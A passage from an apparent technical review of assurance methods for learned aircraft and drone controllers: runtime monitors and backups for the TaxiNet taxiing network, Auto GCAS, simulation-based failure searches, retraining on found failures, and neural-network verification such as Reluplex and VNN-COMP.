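Checking the network's output for impossible jumps is still useful. At 5 m/s with a heading error under 10°, the aircraft moves sideways by less than 0.09 m in the tenth of a second between images, so a 5 m jump in its estimated sideways position must be an error. ASTM calls this dynamic consistency checking. It cannot catch an error that grows slowly. An error that grows by just under 0.09 m per image can reach 2 m in about 2.3 seconds without being detected by this check.

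A monitor with its own position source avoids the problem, but that source has errors too. If satellite positioning can be wrong by 3 m, then for a 5° heading error the monitor must act at 3.9 m from the centreline instead of 6.9 m. A 1° uncertainty in the heading reduces that distance by roughly another 0.3 m. A wide runway has room for these margins, but they could use up the whole width of a narrow taxiway.

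### Three approaches to monitoring a taxiing network

Collins Aerospace built a runtime assurance system for a Boeing taxiing platform in a US defence research programme. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design, which is based on the 2017 edition of F3269 and uses several different monitors. The team used the AGREE tool to check that the parts of the design fit together, and generated some critical components from formal specifications to reduce coding errors. In the demonstration, the team gave the learned component a simulated defect, and the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the parts work together, but it gives little idea of how often the monitors would catch an unplanned defect.

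In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), He, Schumann and Yu, from NASA and Boeing, combined two tools to help choose the monitor's thresholds. SYSAI runs simulations, builds a statistical model of where the system succeeds or fails, and concentrates further runs near the boundary between the two. R2U2 then checks rules on board, typically once or ten times a second. If a rule fails, the aircraft can switch to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, or stop and contact a remote operator.

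The researchers varied the starting position and heading and counted how many runs stayed within a given distance of the centreline. Almost none stayed within 30 feet (9 m), about half stayed within 40 feet (12 m), and all stayed within 50 feet (15 m). Runs that started on the left did better than runs that started on the right, possibly because of a gap in the training images or a problem with the camera position. These results show what the system can do, but the monitor's limit has to be based on the width of the pavement. The 20 m wide runway in the earlier example extends only 10 m either side of the centreline, so a 50-foot limit would pass every run, including those that ended on the grass.

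One of their rules raises an alarm if a heading error above 10° lasts for about ten seconds. At 5 m/s, an aircraft with that error moves 8.7 m sideways in ten seconds, so it would leave the 20 m runway before the alarm sounded. The rule's printed formula has another fault, because read literally it fails as soon as the heading error is between 8° and 10°. A monitor has an advantage over a network because its rules are short enough for engineers to find such mistakes by hand, but they still have to check.

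*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extended the design with a second taxiing network. One network had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. The monitor picks whichever network SYSAI found to be better in the current situation, and uses the conventional backup if neither is good enough. The system blends gradually from one source to the next and has rules against repeated switching. The researchers regard the monitor's choice as an assured result even though both networks are unassured. That claim seems too strong, because the choice rests on a statistical model of simulated runs, and both networks may fail on the same unfamiliar image.

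Engineers can also train the monitor. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this for TaxiNet using VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulations for failures. Each simulated run is cut into short segments, and each segment is labeled by whether the aircraft breaks its requirement soon afterwards. A learning algorithm then searches for patterns that predict these violations. The monitor must predict a violation early enough for the backup to work, which means at least 5.5 seconds ahead in the braking example (0.5 s of delay and 5 s of braking).

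Torfah and colleagues recommend giving the monitor inputs such as weather and time of day, and not the camera image or the network's output. This prevents a dirty lens from misleading both the network and the monitor. But the monitor's output then depends on conditions, not on what the aircraft is doing, so it will miss a failure on a clear afternoon if simulated runs on clear afternoons went well. It would work best alongside a position monitor.

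F3269 requires an assured monitor, so a learned monitor partly brings back the original problem of assuring a learned component. Using another large network as the monitor does little to solve that problem. A small decision tree may be acceptable, because engineers can read it, turn each branch into a written requirement and code it conventionally. They would still need statistical evidence that those branches catch the dangerous cases.

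### Storing a network's known mistakes

Before flight, developers can find a collision-avoidance network's mistakes by comparing its outputs with the table it replaces. A "safety net" is a small extra table that stores the original table's entries wherever the network gets them wrong. The aircraft's computer looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested this on two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs or descents. The best designs had networks with three to five hidden layers that reproduced at least 97% of the table. The complete system, including the stored mistakes, was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents. Both fitted in the memory of current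 aircraft computers.

The researchers describe the output as 100% correct, but this applies only to the grid points in the original table. If the table has entries for aircraft 1,000 and 1,200 feet apart, the comparison does not show what the network advises at 1,100 feet. Rounding every measurement to the nearest grid point would solve this problem but would make the inputs slightly wrong. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over whole regions between grid points, but it used a coarser division and covered a narrower set of encounters. In both versions, "correct" means that the advice matches the table, including any mistakes in it.

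TaxiNet has no such table, so the method can't protect it.

### Auto GCAS

The best service record for this kind of protection comes from a system with no learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a US fighter that is about to hit the ground. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as an example in F3269 and treats the pilot as the unassured function. Pilots are licensed and trained, but on rare occasions they become disoriented or lose consciousness.

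Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force lost 24 people in 34 accidents in which F-16s flew into the ground while under control, according to DefenceTalk. To prevent such accidents, Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, a model of its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether it is about to hit the ground. If so, the system flies an avoidance manoeuvre without waiting for the pilot, who can override it, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says that it starts the recovery at the last instant. Acting late reduces unwanted interruptions for pilots who fly low on purpose, but leaves less room for errors in the map or the position.

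In testing that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one recovery in 560 fails. Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) reported that by 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the system and it had saved four pilots, including one who had passed out. By August 2020 it had saved ten pilots in nine aircraft, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020). The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on two more types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

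These saves are impressive, but estimating the system's success rate would also require knowing how many times it should have acted and didn't, and how many times it acted unnecessarily.

Auto GCAS also depends on shared equipment. Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026, before its fleet had received the system, and the crash renewed complaints about the delay. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails.

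The record supports runtime assurance in favourable circumstances, such as avoiding terrain, which is mapped and does not move, and which an aircraft can usually escape by climbing. Monitoring a taxiing aircraft is harder in some respects because the aircraft must avoid moving vehicles and know its position to within a few metres, although it is slower and can stop.

### False alarms and repeated switching

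Suppose a narrow taxiway leaves a margin of 3 m, and the monitor's position readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 m. An aircraft on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, appears outside the limit on 0.27% of readings. At ten readings a second, a ten-minute taxi produces 6,000 readings and about 16 false alarms.

Requiring three bad readings in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm in 8,500 taxis if the errors were independent. It would also delay the response by 0.2 seconds, during which the aircraft rolls another metre. But satellite positioning errors often last for many seconds, and requiring three readings would do little to prevent the false alarms they cause. False alarms also affect safety, because an unnecessary stop can leave an aircraft on a runway in use, and a crew that has seen many false alarms may turn the system off.

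If the backup takes and returns control at the same threshold, the system is likely to switch repeatedly. The backup steers the aircraft just inside the limit, and the faulty network steers it out again. As the alternating control laws in the previous section showed, switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller is safe on its own. A common solution is to use two thresholds. For example, a backup that steers by satellite position could take over at 6.9 m and return control only when the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline and a minimum time has passed. If the same fault keeps recurring, the backup should keep control.

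Blending the two commands avoids sudden changes, but the commands can cancel each other out. If the network steers 10° right to avoid an obstacle and the backup steers 10° left, an equal blend steers straight into it. Jäger and colleagues give this cancellation as one reason blended controllers are hard to prove safe.

### When the vehicle cannot stop

An aeroplane's backup can't stop it in mid-air, so it needs a manoeuvre that it can continue safely. Consider a fixed-wing drone flying at 20 m/s towards a wall. If its backup turns at a 30° bank, the turn has a radius of

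20² / (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 71 m

With a 0.5 s delay, the monitor must act at least 81 m from the wall. The drone also needs a space about 140 m across to circle in, and more if the wind pushes it sideways. If a gap between buildings is wide enough to fly through but too narrow for that circle, no point inside the gap belongs to the safe set for this backup. The operator then has to avoid the gap or find another backup.

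Circling keeps the aircraft safe only until its battery or fuel runs out, so "for all later time" means long enough to reach a landing place. The monitor's calculation has to include the energy needed for that landing. Similarly, if the aircraft is on a runway in use, the backup has to steer it clear before stopping it.

The German Aerospace Center took a different approach for ALAADy, a cargo drone concept that Nagarajan and colleagues describe. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the backup ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. This damages or destroys the drone but protects people on the ground, which is the purpose of the requirement. The same backup would not work on an aircraft with passengers.

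### How much assurance the learned part still needs

Supporters of runtime assurance sometimes suggest that the learned controller needs little evidence of its own once a monitor and backup surround it. A simple calculation helps to test this claim:

accidents per flight = takeovers needed per flight × probability that a takeover fails

Suppose the limit is one taxiing failure in 100,000 flights, and the monitor and backup fail once in every 1,000 takeovers. The system then meets the limit if the network needs a takeover on at most one flight in 100. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 test flights without a takeover, compared with 300,000 failure-free flights for a network with no backup. This reduction in testing is probably the best argument for runtime assurance.

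The claim is still too strong. If the network needed the backup on every flight, the backup could fail no more than once in 100,000 takeovers. Even the 1,670 successful Auto GCAS tests would be enough evidence only for a network that needed the backup on at most about one flight in 180. Policies trained with a safety filter may need the backup especially often, because Yun and colleagues found that they can come to depend on the filter.

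Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that takeovers are no more likely to fail in the conditions that cause them. Snow breaks this assumption because it hides the centreline, which makes takeovers more likely, and reduces braking, which makes them more likely to fail. If braking falls from 1 m/s² to 0.5 m/s², the aircraft in the first example rolls 27.5 m and drifts 2.4 m, so a monitor that allows for 1.3 m of drift acts too late. If one flight in 100 still needs a takeover, but all the takeovers happen in snow, where one in 50 fails, the accident rate is 20 times the limit.

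Developers therefore need to know when the learned part fails as well as how often. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which the Simplex layer takes its list of failure modes and its thresholds from tests of the learned system. The tests can be much less extensive than those for an unprotected network, but they have to include the conditions in which the backup is weakest.

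The same applies when the network is updated. According to ASTM, one benefit of F3269 is that developers can improve the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. Retraining the network doesn't change the monitor's code or the backup's brakes, but the monitor may switch to the backup more often or in worse weather. The developer should therefore measure the takeover rate again before relying on the old safety case.

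## Searching for failures in simulation

Developers need to know which conditions make a network fail before they set a monitor's thresholds or decide that the network is ready. Falsification is an automated search in simulation for conditions that make a system violate its requirements. It suits rare failures because a simulated crash harms nobody and a computer can repeat a taxi thousands of times. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and a search can miss failures in conditions it doesn't test.

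### The search loop

1. **Describe the scenarios.** An engineer states which situations can occur. Scenic, a programming language made for this, lets the engineer give each feature of the scene a probability distribution and rule out impossible combinations.
2. **Choose the parameters to vary.** These might be the time of day, the type of cloud and the starting position.
3. **Run and score each test.** The simulator runs the closed loop, and a program measures how near the vehicle came to breaking the requirement.
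4. **Choose the next test.** A search method uses the scores so far to pick new parameter values, and the cycle repeats.

The VerifAI toolkit links these steps. Fremont and colleagues extended Scenic so that VerifAI's search methods could set some parameters while Scenic drew the others at random.

VerifAI's score is called robustness, written ρ. For the version of Boeing's requirement that gives the aircraft 10 seconds to reach the centreline, it works out as

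ρ = 1.5 − (largest distance from the centreline, in metres, between 10 and 30 seconds)

A run passes if its score is positive and fails if its score is negative. Runs that stray by 0.4 m and 1.3 m both pass, with scores of 1.1 and 0.2. A search would next try conditions like those of the 1.3 m run, because that run came closer to failing.

The score should be based on the aircraft's path, not on the error in the network's estimates. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) compared the two for a taxiing network. From some starting positions, the aircraft recovered despite poor estimates, while from others it left the runway even though the initial error was small.

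### Random sampling and guided search

Random sampling ignores the scores and draws every test from the same distribution. It is simple, and the share of tests that fail estimates the probability of failure under that distribution, but it is slow when failures are rare. If a failure requires each of four parameters to fall in a particular 5% of its range, random sampling hits that combination about once in 160,000 runs, which takes eight weeks at 30 seconds a run.

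Guided search is meant to find failures sooner. In the cross-entropy method, the computer runs a batch of tests, keeps those with the worst scores, fits a new distribution to them and draws the next batch from it. This works if scores get steadily worse as the conditions approach a failure. If a paint mark misleads the network only when the mark is in view, runs elsewhere on the runway score normally and don't help direct the search toward the mark.

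A guided search can also find mostly one kind of failure and miss the rest. In a simulated driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two regions and too many from a region where failures were rare. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into examples of failures, matched the true distribution of failures better. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports a similar advantage on five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions.

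### What made TaxiNet fail

The two main searches for failures in camera-based taxiing date from 2020. Later work has mostly tried to make searches more efficient or to find more varied failures.

For the VerifAI study, Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers a version of TaxiNet without describing its training images, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in that data. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion. The researchers varied the five conditions in the earlier operating-domain table and the starting distance along the runway, and ran each test for 30 seconds.

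TaxiNet violated the requirement in 44.8% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%, so guided search was unnecessary at this stage. Fremont and colleagues then plotted the score against each parameter to look for causes.

In the early morning, TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline, which the researchers attributed to dim light. At the intersection with obscured markings mentioned earlier, between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, the score fell to around −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 m off the centreline.

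The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the reverse was true. Brightness could not explain the poor afternoon performance, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that cloud makes it much fainter. They ran new tests under a clear sky, changing only the time of day, with and without X-Plane's shadows. Without shadows, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

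The shadow explanation is therefore stronger than the other two, which are based on inspecting the images. The overall failure rate alone would not have been enough to identify any of these explanations.

### The most likely sequence of disturbances

Julian and colleagues used a different method, adaptive stress testing, which trains a search algorithm by reinforcement learning to make the controller fail. The algorithm disturbs the camera images, and its reward favours disturbances that are likely to occur:

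- If the aircraft has left the taxiway, R = 0.
- While the run continues, R = log p(a), where p(a) is the likelihood of disturbance a.
- If the run ends without a failure, R = −α − β × (distance from a failure).

Because α and β are very large, the algorithm first learns to cause a failure. It then searches for the failing sequence with the highest sum of log p(a), which is the most likely one if the disturbances are independent.

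Each small image has 128 pixels, too many to search directly. The researchers used Marabou, a tool for analysing neural networks, to find the pixel changes that push the rudder command furthest left or right without changing any pixel by more than δ. The search then chose only a direction and a size δ for each image. It treated larger changes as less likely, using a normal distribution whose standard deviation, judging by the reported likelihoods, was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

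The table gives the results with δ limited to 0.035. Tree search explores sequences from one starting position, while deep Q-learning trains a policy that works from any starting position.

| Search method | Choices per image | Images before failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 21 | −147.9 |
| Tree search | 6 | 46 | −249.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 28 | −197.2 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 27 | −166.7 |
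| Tree search with random pixel changes | Not stated | No failure | None |

The random baseline tried 5,000 pixel patterns for each image and kept the one that changed the command most, which took about as long as running Marabou. The baseline never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline. Using Marabou instead of random search made a large difference, at least for disturbances of individual pixels.

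The method finds a likely failure, but not necessarily the most likely one. The six choices included both choices from the smaller search, so tree search could have returned the same 21-image sequence. Instead, it returned one that was about 10⁴⁴ times less likely by the method's own measure.

The reward also treats a stain or shadow that lasts for 20 images as 20 independent events, so it greatly underestimates the probability of lasting disturbances, which are the main danger for TaxiNet.

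The search was still useful for diagnosis. At this limit, constantly pushing the aircraft left wasn't enough to take it off the taxiway, so the algorithm steered it right and then sharply left, making it cross the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway otherwise. A developer could respond by collecting more training images at the gaps.

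### Working backwards from the runway edge

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, started from the failure and worked backwards. They defined, for each starting state x,

V(x) = the smallest value of 10 − |p| along the path that starts at x

where p is the cross-track error and the runway edge is 10 m from the centreline. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft will leave the runway.

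The researchers laid a grid of about a million states over a 150 m stretch of runway. X-Plane drew the image at each grid point, and they recorded the steering command that the network's estimates produced. A computer then worked back from the edge, marking each state whose command leads to a state already known to be unsafe. Many paths pass through the same states, so drawing each image only once saves a great deal of time.

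The whole analysis took 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a separate run from every grid point. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because finding a failure doesn't take a million runs. The researchers' subtlest example turned up once in 145 random runs on average, which takes about 15 minutes at six seconds a run. The main benefit is the map of unsafe states, because engineers can use odd bulges in it to decide where to look.

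They traced one such bulge to a strip marking at the side of the runway, which the network mistook for the centreline. When they covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded from the same position at night, because the network could no longer detect the marking. Elsewhere, darkness hid the centreline and caused new failures.

The map's grid points are 1.5 m apart along the runway, so it can miss a failure that occurs only between them. It also covers only one lighting condition at a time. In a 2024 study, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the grid with a neural network trained on about a million samples, which let them cover three times of day and two cloud conditions together. They repeated this for five runways.

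In that study, clouds and the aircraft's evening shadow made little difference, though both had strongly affected Boeing's network. The later study used a different network, which takes a heavily shrunken image as input, and the researchers attribute its tolerance of cloud to the averaging done when the image is shrunk. A list of failures therefore applies to one trained network, not to camera-based taxiing in general.

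### Failure searches for drones

Much of the recent work on drones comes from a testing competition that began in 2024. Entrants write programs that place box-shaped obstacles in a simulated arena so that a drone flies dangerously close to them, usually meaning within 1.5 m. The drone uses PX4-Avoidance, whose route planner is a conventional algorithm, not a trained policy. The search methods mostly use only the obstacles and the resulting flight, so developers could apply them to a learned controller too.

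A full simulation can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). The paper's tool first screens candidate tests in a cruder simulator that runs about ten times faster.

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) screens tests with a small neural network that predicts how close a drone will come to two obstacles, given their size, position and angle. The researchers trained the network on one straight flight and reused it on other missions by rotating and shifting the obstacles to match. The drone came within 1.5 m of an obstacle in 375 of 900 full simulations (42%), compared with about 10% for tests from the random generator that had supplied the training data.

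Training the surrogate took 2,716 simulations, which reduces the saving. Counting these, finding the 375 dangerous cases took 3,616 runs, a rate of again about 10%. The surrogate saves simulations only if developers reuse it on many more missions. A surrogate for a learned controller would also go out of date whenever the controller was retrained.

The surrogate's predictions were less accurate on the new missions. The typical error was 0.5 m on the original flight but 1.35 m and 1.46 m on missions that crossed the obstacle area two or three times. Those errors are nearly as large as the 1.5 m limit, so the surrogate may have rejected dangerous tests that nobody then simulated.

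Shrinah and colleagues also found that varied obstacles did not produce equally varied flights. Their tests had the most diverse obstacle layouts in the 2026 comparison but ranked only third or fourth for diversity of flight paths. A hundred dangerous tests may therefore reveal only a few distinct faults. The 2026 competition rules give diversity half the weight in the ranking, up from a quarter in 2025.

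In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), an automated tester turned suspected flaws in drone autopilots into simulator tests. It produced a valid test, meaning one that runs and checks the right thing, for 36 of 50 suspected flaws at the first attempt and for 46 by the third. These figures don't measure how many of the flaws were real.

### Real faults and simulator artefacts

When a simulated aircraft leaves the runway, the fault may lie in the controller or the simulator. Repeating the run is a sensible first check. The drone simulator does not produce exactly the same flight each time, so the competition averages three simulations of each test.

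Developers can then change one suspected cause and keep everything else the same, as in the tests with the shadow and the painted strip. Chakraborty and Bansal did this with an indoor robot whose network steered it into one wall. When they recoloured that wall to match another, the network planned a path along the floor.

These tests identify the cause of a failure within the simulator, but the real world may differ. Turning off shadows in X-Plane would remove the failure even if the simulator draws them darker than a real camera would record them. A developer could check for this by photographing the real runway from the same position at the same time of day, then giving the network both the photograph and the simulated image. The network's estimates should agree, whether or not the images look alike to a person.

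Akinwande and colleagues use a check of this kind on a learned model that generates runway images. They compare the network's estimates on generated images with those on images kept out of training, and plot the median and the middle half of the results. For a safety case, the extremes would matter more, because the middle half leaves out the images most likely to cause a failure. Julian and colleagues left the comparison of X-Plane with a real aircraft to future work.

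The simulated motion can also be wrong. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a policy in a simulator where a bug made turning about twice as hard as in reality. The bug was discovered only after the policy had flown successfully on a real aircraft. It did little damage because it made the task harder. If it had made turning easier, a failure search in the same simulator would have passed manoeuvres that the aircraft could not fly.

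Real tests sometimes confirm a weakness found in simulation. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone with a trained policy crashed in two of six flights through the most crowded arena. Both crashes happened in tight clusters of obstacles, as in the simulated flights. Two crashes are limited evidence, but they suggest that the weakness seen in simulation was real.

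Some tests also fall between pure simulation and a fully real test. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) notes that PX4 works with simulators that include the drone's actual hardware. *VizFlyt* (2025) generates photorealistic camera images in real time, so developers can test a drone's software without real obstacles.

### Retraining on the failures

Once developers have found a failure and judged it real, the obvious response is to retrain the network with images of it. Fremont and colleagues first generated entirely new training sets, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same. They tested each new network on the same range of conditions as before.

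| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the test scenarios | 82% | 3.9% |
| Even spread over the test scenarios | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. Spreading the images evenly instead of drawing them at random barely changed the pass rate, but it cut the number of aircraft leaving the runway by a factor of six. The training and test conditions came from the same scenarios on the same runway, so these gains may not carry over to another airport.

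The network retrained with extra intersection images had the best overall result, but it did worse than the two other retrained networks along the rest of the runway. Even at the intersection, the aircraft typically strayed by several metres. An overall pass rate can rise while a network becomes less reliable on most runs. For example, if the intersection affects 10% of runs, and retraining raises the pass rate there from 10% to 60% but lowers it elsewhere from 91% to 89%, the overall rate rises from about 83% to 86%.

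Adding images to an existing set worked less well. The researchers took the network trained on random draws, which passed 82% of runs, and trained it further with 20% more images. Its pass rate rose to 85% when the added images were random, stayed at 82% when they came from failures found by a cross-entropy search, and fell to 73% when they were only intersection images.

Chakraborty and colleagues had a similar result when they added failure images from one runway and retrained their network. The set of unsafe starting states shrank by 20%, but on another runway some starting positions became less safe than before. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, in which training on new examples damages what a network had already learned. They also warn that a retrained network can have new kinds of failure.

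If developers rerun only the tests that failed, they will see what improved but not what got worse, so they need to repeat all the earlier tests on the new network and search again for failures.

### When a search finds nothing

If a long run of random tests produces no failures, developers can put an upper limit on the failure rate for that mix of conditions in that simulator. A guided search doesn't provide such a limit, because its deliberately chosen tests don't represent normal operation. If it finds no failures, the controller may be good, but it's also possible that the score didn't guide the search towards failures or that nobody varied the parameter that matters. For example, a search that varied only the weather would not have found the failure at the runway intersection.

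*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that a self-driving system that passes a critical test may still fail less critical ones. The painted strip is an example from taxiing. An engineer who tested only at night, assuming it was the worst case, would have missed a failure that happens in clear morning light.

Developers can test the search by planting a fault. They might add 2 m to TaxiNet's estimate along one 50 m stretch of a 2,000 m runway, just enough to push the aircraft past its 1.5 m limit. With random starting points and 30-second runs, only about one run in 20 would cross the whole stretch. A search that can't find the planted fault provides little evidence that the network has no others.

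## Proving properties mathematically

A failure search can test millions of conditions and still leave others untested. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. Current tools can often do this for a single network of moderate size. Proving that a camera-guided aircraft stays on a taxiway is much harder, because it first requires a mathematical description of the images the camera might produce.

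### A network of two units

Many verification tools work best on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The following network uses two of them to limit a steering command x to between −1° and 1°:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 1

Each unit is either off (its output is zero) or on. The pattern of on and off units splits the inputs into regions, and within each region the network is a simple linear formula:

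| Input x | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Off | Off | −1 |
| −1 to 1 | On | Off | x |
| Above 1 | On | On | 1 |

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −3 and 3. In this example, the table is enough to check this, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so listing the regions is infeasible for a network with hundreds of units.

Bound propagation avoids the list by passing the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 4 and the second's between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4 − 0 − 1 = 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the first unit's value at x = 3 with a value the second unit has only when x is 1 or less.

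Tools get a tighter bound by enclosing each unit between straight lines that still depend on x. Over this range, h₁ is at most ⅔(x + 3) and h₂ is at least ⅔(x − 1). Substituting these gives

y ≤ ⅔(x + 3) − ⅔(x − 1) − 1 = 1.67

To close the remaining gap, the tool splits the problem at x = 1. Below 1, the second unit is off and the first is at most 2, so y is at most 1. Above 1, both units are on and y = (x + 1) − (x − 1) − 1 = 1. Both halves meet the limit, so the proof is complete. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

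### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex proofs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its decision table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it, each with 300 ReLUs. Comparing the networks with the table, as safety nets do, checks them only at the table's grid points, but a proof can also cover the points between. The researchers wanted to prove, for example, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is ahead and approaching within a stated range of distances.

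Each unit in the network has two possible states, so 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that having two cases at each unit quickly made the problem too large for earlier solvers. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than before, and tested it on a prototype of the ACAS Xu networks.

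Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, it lets a ReLU's output differ from the correct value for its input, then repairs the mismatch later. To prove that y stays below 1.1 in the two-unit network, it would look for a counterexample with y = 1.1 or more. It might begin with x = 0 and set the first unit's output to 2.1, which satisfies the linear equations but not the ReLU, whose input is only 1. Raising x to 1.1 repairs the first unit but turns the second one on, which lowers y to 1. If such repairs keep failing, the solver checks separately the cases where the second unit is on and where it is off. y cannot reach 1.1 in either case, so there is no counterexample.

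The solver saves time because it often finishes after splitting on only a few units. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the method as sound and complete, meaning its answers are correct and, given enough time, it will either prove the property or find a counterexample.

ACAS Xu was unusually well suited to mathematical proof because its networks take a few numbers as input, such as distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can define "directly ahead and approaching" as a range for each number, but nobody can write similar ranges for the pixels of a taxiway photograph.

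### What the current tools can do

ACAS Xu is still a standard test, and MathWorks uses it in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a tutorial for a commercial toolbox. The α,β-CROWN tool combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and tunes the slopes of its bounding lines on a graphics processor.

The same tool won the latest annual competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

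The 2026 tasks included image classifiers far larger than the ACAS Xu networks. But a typical image task is to check whether any small change to the pixels of one picture could change the network's classification. A proof about a large image network therefore usually covers only slight variations of one picture, rather than every picture of a taxiway.

The organisers penalise false proofs heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If all the tools wrongly report a proof, nobody will notice. An applicant who relies on a proof should probably check it with a second, unrelated tool.

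Rounding also causes trouble, because the properties describe exact numbers while the tools and networks calculate with rounded ones. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance in counterexamples that can overturn another tool's proof. A counterexample whose output misses the stated condition by up to 0.0001 still earns points but can't overturn a proof. For an aircraft, engineers could leave a margin for these differences, as they can for the installed network.

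### Following the closed loop

Reachability analysis shows where a series of decisions could take the vehicle, which a proof about one decision does not. It computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from given starting states. If the set contains no unsafe state, the modelled system is safe. If it does contain one, the result is usually inconclusive, because the computed set is larger than the true one and may include unsafe states that the vehicle can't reach.

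The excess can grow with every step. Suppose a taxiing aircraft is on the centreline with a heading error anywhere from −10° to 10°, and the network's estimates are perfect. The steering law commands up to 4.4° in the opposite direction, which turns the aircraft by about that much in one second, so the heading error falls to 5.6° at most. An analysis that stores only the range of headings and the range of commands has lost track of which command goes with which heading. It has to allow for an aircraft at 10° turning another 4.4° outwards. Ignoring sideways movement, the results are:

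| Time | True heading error, at most | Computed from separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0° | 10.0° |
| 1 s | 5.6° | 14.4° |
| 2 s | 3.1° | 20.7° |
| 3 s | 1.8° | 29.9° |

The aircraft is straightening up, but the analysis shows it swinging increasingly off course. Tools reduce this overestimate by dividing the starting states into small cells or by keeping formulas that link each command to the state that produced it.

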